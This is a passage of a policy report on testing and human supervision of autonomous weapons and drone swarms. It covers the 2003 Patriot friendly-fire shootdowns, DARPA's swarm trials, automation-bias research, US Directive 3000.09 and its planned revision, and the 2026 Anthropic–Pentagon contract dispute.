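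Testers can increase the group size in steps, as the Melbourne company did when it trained pilots with between one and 1,050 drones. They also need to repeat the tests with drones missing, messages delayed and one drone sending wrong information. Each flight of the full swarm is only one trial, and nobody is likely to run thousands of these flights with expendable weapons before a war. Simulation can replace some of the missing flights if it predicts crashes better than the Delft racing team's simulator did.

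### What military swarms do now

In credible reports of military swarms, a person supervises several drones and chooses the target, while software flies the drones. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe Ukrainian systems in which drones share information and software determines which one is best placed to continue the mission. An operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. They write that software from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

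Fink and Westlake acknowledge that they develop such systems, so they benefit if the systems appear to work well. Their figure shows only that soldiers use the software a lot. They do not say how many of the missions involved several drones coordinating, or how many missions failed.

A demonstration in Maryland shows more clearly how the operator and the drones divide the work. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report, an operator from the company Auterion launched five quadcopters towards an old British tank. The operator marked five spots on the tank in the picture from the lead drone and pressed a button. The drones, carrying chalk instead of explosives, flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another. Under the American definitions this is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the tank. The test was a company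 demonstration in an open field, with one large target and apparently no jamming.

Other reports cover earlier stages. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters sending pictures to soldiers on the ground. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has shown one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it was developing software for one person to control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles (*Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms*, 2026).

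No published evidence suggests that the six or so radio-silent drones over Zaporizhzhia coordinated by sight, as the drones with depth cameras do, though they could in principle have done so. Drones with the same program and destination would have arrived together even without coordinating.

None of these accounts gives a rate of collisions, wrong targets or failed missions. Swarmer could make its 100,000 missions much more informative by publishing how many drones flew on each one and how the losses were distributed. Single losses scattered across many missions would suggest independent faults, while the loss of whole groups on a few missions would suggest a shared fault.

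## Human supervision: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the DARPA swarm trials

Current military swarms rely on a person to choose or confirm the target. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that the software in the US Army's Patriot missile system follows written rules and does not use a neural network. This makes Patriot a fairly clean test of how much such a person adds. In the first two weeks of the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, even though trained soldiers were at the controls.

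### A missile battery with two modes

Patriot's software tracks objects by radar and classifies each one by how it flies. Soldiers in a truck-mounted cabin see a symbol for each object's class on their screens. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. Hawley writes that the Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step. In an unpublished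 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

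The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's finding that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the Patriot crew had waited. But the Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and to recognise general threats rather than false alarms. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The board thought the definition should have matched the weapons Iraq had.

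The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF would both fail to reply, so the missing reply only appeared to be separate evidence of a missile.

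According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules. Following them more closely would therefore not have saved the Tornado.

### The F/A-18

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so a system in automatic mode could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

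On 2 April the screens showed a ballistic missile over central Iraq. In Hawley's account, this was a false track produced by radar interference. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars could create these "ghost tracks" when several operated close together and tracked the same aircraft. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, looking for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

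The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, which differs in saying that operators mistook the jet itself for a missile and that the command centre ordered the launch. It also describes how two batteries and the command centre reported the same missile and became "increasingly confident" that it was real. Like drones that run the same recognition network, they treated matching reports as independent evidence, although the reports probably shared a cause.

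*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the crew had only seconds to act. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, relied on unnamed Army sources for his account of the shootdown. They said the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the crew's own position. An operator could press a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which may be why the accounts still conflict.

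### A rare error among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth was a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

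The Patriot shootdowns are another example of the base-rate problem. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, a rate so low that testers could easily have missed the fault. But by Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements shot down friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF, weak links between air defence systems, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Developers left user feedback until the design was nearly finished, so operators had to compensate for faults that exercises had already revealed. Pilots also knew about the faults and feared flying near Patriots. Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked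 on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery.

More operator control requires attentive operators. An Army general described their job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a system that nearly always works, and that they take longer to step in because they have had little to do. They check the system less after it has worked for a long time, and they lose skills they rarely practise. Hawley therefore thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

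### Telling good advice from bad

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, relied on advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The researchers then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, said it came from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

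They changed it 23 percent of the time. With advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer. People who had scored well in practice rounds deferred less.

People are right to change a wrong answer when the advice is correct, so the more useful figure is the share of changes that corrected an error. Among people who had done badly in practice, only about half of the changes made by those who knew little about AI were corrections, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those who knew the most about AI, nearly 70 percent were corrections.

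The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the percentages may not hold for soldiers. The experiment may also understate the problem, because participants made their own judgement before they saw the advice, while a drone operator often sees the machine's label first. The advice was also often wrong, so participants did not become complacent after a long run of correct answers, as Patriot crews might.

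It is much less clear how well people check AI advice in real targeting. ARI's April 2026 paper cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude within Maven, a military targeting system, in the war with Iran. The reports describe both faster target production and targeting errors, though ARI does not establish that the AI caused the errors. ARI says it is still unclear whether analysts can properly assess so many recommendations.

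### One commander and a hundred robots

A swarm's supervisor also has to oversee many machines at once. DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested this in mock towns on US Army training grounds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

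The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, with symbols for the robots. In the main shifts the swarm had 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander directed in the same way. The count of a hundred robots therefore usually included simulated ones.

Commands were "tactics", such as surveying a building, surrounding it or exploring inside. The commander could pick a building and a tactic, and a central program would choose suitable robots nearby. Each robot then planned its own route. Before a shift, the team prepared a plan with several phases, which the commander started one at a time. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, Julie Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments.

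To measure workload, the team recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 percent, reached that threshold.

Some periods were much busier than the average. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and the commander was overloaded in 16 percent of estimates over 35 minutes. The longest overload came after most of the visitors had left and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries. Clearing traffic jams and writing new orders by hand also overloaded the commander. The commander was therefore busiest when the automation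 needed help, which is also when a supervisor is most likely to miss something else.

There are several reasons to treat the 3 percent cautiously. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to build the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload, which one commander considered the biggest part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing. Stress also seems to have raised some scores, so the errors do not all run in one direction. Other people also helped the commander by changing batteries, watching for safety problems and running the central program.

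The trials show that one expert can keep a large swarm busy, but they did not test target selection realistically. Printed markers stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and each robot looked up a marker's meaning in a table. The workload score also does not measure how often a commander would notice that a robot had chosen the wrong target.

### A time budget

Suppose each drone in a swarm proposes a target about once every 300 seconds, and a supervisor needs 10 seconds to judge each proposal. The share of the supervisor's time that this takes up is:

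busy share = number of drones × 10 / 300

With 30 drones the supervisor has no time left over. Delays start well before that, because proposals arrive at irregular times and sometimes bunch together. If they arrive at random and every decision takes the same time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the supervisor looks at a proposal:

average wait = 10 × busy share / (2 × (1 − busy share))

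| Drones | Busy share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | about 1 second |
| 15 | 50% | 5 seconds |
| 24 | 80% | 20 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 45 seconds |
| 30 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 24 drones to 27 more than doubles the wait. If a truck stays in view for 30 seconds, a supervisor with 24 drones will on average finish judging it just as it disappears. Interruptions make the wait longer. With 15 drones, about 11 proposals would arrive during an overload as long as the one on 16 November.

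ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had longer than that for a single picture. A minimum for each attack also does not guarantee that the supervisor can give each one five seconds of attention. If ten drones start their countdowns together, the supervisor has half a second for each, so the rule would also need to limit how many countdowns one person can face at once.

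### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

A supervisor can approve each attack, veto attacks that the machine has already decided on, or set limits beforehand on where, when and what the machine may attack. Approval and veto can use the same screen and allow the same ten seconds for a decision, but an attack that nobody reviews in time goes ahead only under veto.

Suppose 20 drones each propose a target at the same moment, and 10 of the targets are wrong. A supervisor who never makes a mistake has 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds to review each proposal. The supervisor can therefore review six, on average three valid and three wrong. Suppose also that a boundary drawn the day before would rule out five of the wrong targets and none of the valid ones.

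| Supervision | Valid targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Veto | 10 | 7 |
| Boundary only | 10 | 5 |
| Boundary and veto | 10 | 3 |
| Approval | 3 | 0 |
| Boundary and approval | 4 | 0 |

Requiring approval prevents every wrong attack here but also most of the valid ones, which creates pressure to decide faster. A supervisor who approves all 20 at three seconds each, without really looking, produces the same results as the first row.

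Even a careful supervisor can approve many wrong attacks when valid targets are rare. The detector in the Zaporizhzhia example flagged about 10 valid targets and 100 false ones. Checking them all would take 18 minutes. If the supervisor approved 95 percent of the valid targets and rejected 90 percent of the false ones, slightly more than half of the approved attacks would still be on the wrong objects.

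The harm that doing nothing could cause should largely determine which method an army uses. A drone can usually hold fire safely, which is a good reason to require approval, but if a missile defence battery holds fire, the people it protects may die. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took over authority for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, but Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because there is often too little time to ask permission. Operators who intervened too much during a large missile attack could be overwhelmed, so Hawley accepts a high level of automation in that situation.

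Setting limits beforehand gives people hours instead of seconds to decide, so they can consult maps and colleagues. Two such limits might have saved the Tornado: a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile, and a return route planned around the Patriot batteries. But someone has to foresee the situation. A boundary drawn in the morning still allows an attack on an ambulance that drives into the area at noon. The OFFSET commander mostly worked this way, using plans made in advance and controlling when each phase began, but could still stop individual robots.

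### Errors that people caught

Patriot crews also stopped some mistakes. According to Riggs's sources, a second battery, about 100 miles further back, saw Lieutenant White's lead aircraft displayed as a ballistic missile and received orders to fire. Its officers had more time, waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire. The next day, the battery involved in the shootdown had lost contact with its command post when 15 missiles appeared on its screen at once. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back.

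Riggs also reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. Patriot fired on very few of them, so crews probably rejected many, although some may have disappeared on their own or posed no apparent threat. This is the best evidence in the Patriot case for keeping a person involved, but it comes from unnamed sources and nobody published a count.

The officers who held fire had time to check the speed data or already knew that the system made this kind of error. A supervisor who sees only the machine's label has neither advantage. Hawley therefore wants crews to learn from experience when to doubt a system, and to train on difficult cases instead of rote drills. Explanations from the software may help less than they seem to, as the apartment-price experiment suggested.

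People can also make mistakes when the machine's data is correct. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. The crew had about four minutes, far longer than either Patriot crew had. But the display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare altitude readings themselves during a fight.

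### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that nominal supervision protects the organisation more than the people at risk. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Hawley writes that the Pentagon's old requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having someone at the console, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

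The investigations give this argument some support. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the *Vincennes* case, *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain in the official report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. It argues that military investigators tend to avoid examining the design process for fear of implicating senior procurement officials.

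The operators were not always blamed, however. Central Command announced that the F/A-18 shootdown warranted no disciplinary action, and the British board listed the software's criteria, the training and the missing communications among the causes of the Tornado's loss. Removing the operators would not have fixed those faults, and it would also have removed the officers who held fire.

An army can measure whether a supervisor is a real safeguard. Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. Testers could similarly insert wrong targets among a swarm's proposals and count how many the supervisor rejects. If the supervisor caught all of 300 independent planted errors, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, for errors of that kind and at that pace. Planted errors would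 also give a bored operator something to find. They would have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, and testers would have to use them only in exercises, because missing one in combat could lead to a real attack.

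## United States rules: Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The Patriot officers who held their fire in 2003 had time to doubt their screens, but American policy does not guarantee that time to a person supervising an autonomous weapon. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which also defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for American policy. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, but none was publicly known by early December, three months after the deadline.

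### What the 2023 text requires

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. None of the races or dogfights met this standard. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", so testing a single drone would not be enough for a swarm.

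Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must end the attack. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a weapon that searched a whole province for a week could comply if its commander intended that.

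The directive also sets no acceptable failure rate. Tests have to provide "sufficient confidence", so one official could accept 30 flights without a failure while another could demand 3,000. The Pentagon's research chief has to oversee work on minimum thresholds for reliability.

The directive requires technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a mistaken attack. It does not distinguish between a controller that people can read and a separate explanation produced afterwards. A developer might therefore offer saliency maps as evidence of compliance, despite their weaknesses.

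### No ban, and no required loop

Many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe the directive is stricter than it is. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS called this "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts that. If a person does approve every American attack today, commanders could change that practice without amending the directive.

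The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander who studies a drone's test results, chooses the area and time of its use, and launches it may have exercised appropriate judgment without seeing the target.

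The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles and a flow chart. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) nevertheless saw it as permission to proceed, because it clarified how a developer could get an autonomous weapon approved.

The directive governs weapon systems, so it probably does not cover planning software that only recommends targets to analysts, though such software matters a great deal in current wars. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the error, but better drone testing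 would not have prevented it.

### Two reviews, with exceptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operations). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding.

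| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The weapon, its controls and the training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Correcting faults | – | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |

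Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. They include most drones now in use, even those that steer themselves to a target a pilot has marked. The review is also not required for supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects rather than people, or for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would fit the exemption for supervised defence. The exemption is sensible because a missile attack leaves so little time to respond, but Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

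The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". This removes the requirement that three officials outside the programme verify the test results, but not the duty to test the weapon.

Outsiders know almost nothing about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on particular weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons. Either the Pentagon has reviewed some weapons in secret or it has classed everything so far as exempt.

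### Retesting a weapon that keeps changing

The directive requires appropriate testing after any change to a weapon, to check that its critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service says this includes changes due to machine learning. This is manageable for a missile whose software changes every few years, but harder for a drone maker at war, which might retrain its recognition network every four weeks as the seasons change and the enemy tries new camouflage.

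Suppose each version has to earn its own record, a test flight costs $500 in crew time, repairs and use of the range, and one team can fly 30 tests a day. The rule of three then gives:

| Claimed failure rate | Flights without a failure | Time for one team | Cost per version | Cost of 13 versions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 30 | 1 day | $15,000 | $195,000 |
| Under 1% | 300 | 10 days | $150,000 | $1.95 million |
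| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 days | $1.5 million | $19.5 million |

At the strictest level, one team would still be testing the January version in April, after the maker had replaced it three times. Four teams could finish in 25 days, leaving three days to use the drone before the next version arrived.

Testing a version costs the same however many drones an army buys. Testing to the 1 percent level adds 1.5 percent to the price of 10,000 drones at $1,000 each, but 75 percent to the price of 200. Thorough testing is therefore very expensive for many small units that each modify their own drones. It is affordable for a large force that uses one common model, although all of its drones then have the same faults.

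Engineers can reduce the number of test flights by running the old and new networks on the same 60,000 recorded images and checking only the cases where they disagree. If there are 40, one person can examine them all in an afternoon. This is good evidence that the new version is no worse on familiar scenes, but weak evidence about the new camouflage that prompted the retraining, because the old recordings contain little of it. The test flights should therefore focus on that camouflage.

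The directive encourages automated tests and simulation "whenever feasible", but it leaves much else open to interpretation. Each new "operating state" needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. For a drone, the states might be searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining could change which objects the drone attacks without adding a new state. The general rule would still require some testing, but the Pentagon's testing director could largely decide how much.

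It is similarly unclear when retraining requires another senior review. A new version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. Officials would face up to 26 reviews a year for one drone if monthly retraining counted as a substantial difference, but a weapon could change completely in small steps if retraining never counted. One solution would be to approve the retraining procedure and the tests every version must pass, instead of one fixed set of weights.

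### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, quarrelled over who should decide whether AI is reliable enough for a weapon. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

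Amodei argued publicly that day that current frontier models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them for this purpose would endanger American troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence.

On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court majority found enough evidence for the department to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

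Anthropic was concerned with how often a model makes mistakes, and the Pentagon with whether it would be available and follow instructions. Both concerns are legitimate, since a model is dangerous if it picks the wrong target or if it stops working during a battle because its maker objects. But a promise of "any lawful use" does not lower an error rate, and no published test measures Claude's error rate at selecting targets. Without contractual limits from the supplier, the department's own testing and review have to identify an unreliable model.

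The legal position is still unsettled. The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers. In a parallel case, District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August, finding that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no good reason to expect sabotage. Her ruling was still in effect as of late September.

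*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made this request in October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

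### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which turned the Pentagon's position in the dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

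The memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and a review every year after that, but it gives little detail about what should change. The new version must allow for fast-moving AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's wider aims, which include both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and "rigorous" testing. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, so it neither protects that requirement nor orders the Pentagon to drop it.

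The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". To apply the second definition, the Pentagon would have to test weapons outside their intended conditions, which most of the experiments with learned controllers have not done. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI by early October, and for a plan that includes a national security test range.

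The public does not know whether the Pentagon has finished the revision or what it would change. Just Security recommends updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure. The 2023 version was cleared for public release, but a new one could be restricted. By law, the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain why, so members may learn of a revision before the public does.

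Congress also requires the Pentagon to report to it every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* gives the text of a newer rule about waivers. Within 30 days of issuing one, the secretary must state the reason, describe the weapon, and say how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The rule also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09.

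In June, before the Senate's draft of the next defence bill had reached the floor, NOTUS reported that it would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon could then no longer change those rules without Congress, as it can by rewriting the directive. The draft would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, and would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define that phrase, so the Pentagon would still decide how much judgment is enough.

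### Fewer testers and a new command

Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes, and determines what data the services must collect once a weapon is in use. The director's office is independent of the services that buy weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant.

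The services still have to test their own weapons, and many cheap drones were probably never under the office's direct supervision. The cut matters more for shared work such as setting standards for retesting, which the Pentagon needs more of as software changes faster. A service that wants a weapon may now face fewer independent questions about its test results.

Existing rules do not guarantee careful work either. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on military AI projects, including some for recognising targets. Officials said the projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's principles for ethical AI,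 so a revision that kept every safeguard could still achieve little if projects did not follow them.

Hegseth has been reorganising the department to get unmanned weapons faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes a new manager for all unmanned systems, who reports directly to the department's top leadership. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

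A planning team has until 1 October 2027 to give the command an initial capability. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

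The new command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", which could let it buy weapons as well as use them. The 2023 directive assigns the detailed work of testing to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. Other combatant commands mainly have to use weapons as testers and reviewers approved. If the new command buys its own drones, the revised directive should state who tests them, and preferably involve someone outside the command.

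### Delay and danger

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also harms people, because troops who face drone attacks now can't use a defence that is still in review. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that rivals are fielding autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date in six months. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued guidance in November to speed up the purchase and fielding of weapons that shoot down drones.

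Some delays do not make weapons safer. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), GAO compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies, which test repeatedly as they develop a product. It concluded that wider use of those practices could improve weapons testing and speed up purchases, and made 13 recommendations.

But there is little public evidence that the senior review in Directive 3000.09 causes much of the delay. The Pentagon does not disclose which weapons it has reviewed or how long the reviews took. Supervised defences against drones are generally exempt, so slow purchases of those weapons must usually have other causes. If the review is a serious obstacle, the Pentagon could support its case by publishing the number of reviews and their average length, without revealing anything about individual weapons.

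In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, warned that a hurried revision that weakened safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. A host country might then close its bases or airspace to the United States, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack. The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 shows that allies can be in danger even when no enemy exploits the fault.

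Gallego asked for answers by 26 June to questions including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Gallego also told NOTUS that removing people from decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Better testing would not answer that objection, because a more reliable weapon might make going to war even easier.

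Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, is less worried about the update because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. This argument is good for weapons that fail to hit the enemy, since units notice those failures quickly. It is weaker for rare attacks on the wrong people, which may not show up in ordinary use until someone dies. Horowitz still wants Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force.

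The disagreement partly depends on numbers that neither side has published. Suppose a new defence against drones would save two soldiers a month, and extra tests would delay it by three months, so that six soldiers would die in the meantime. If the tests have a one in five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 40 people, they save eight lives on average and justify the delay. If the chance is only one in ten, they save four on average, and it would be better to field the weapon without them.

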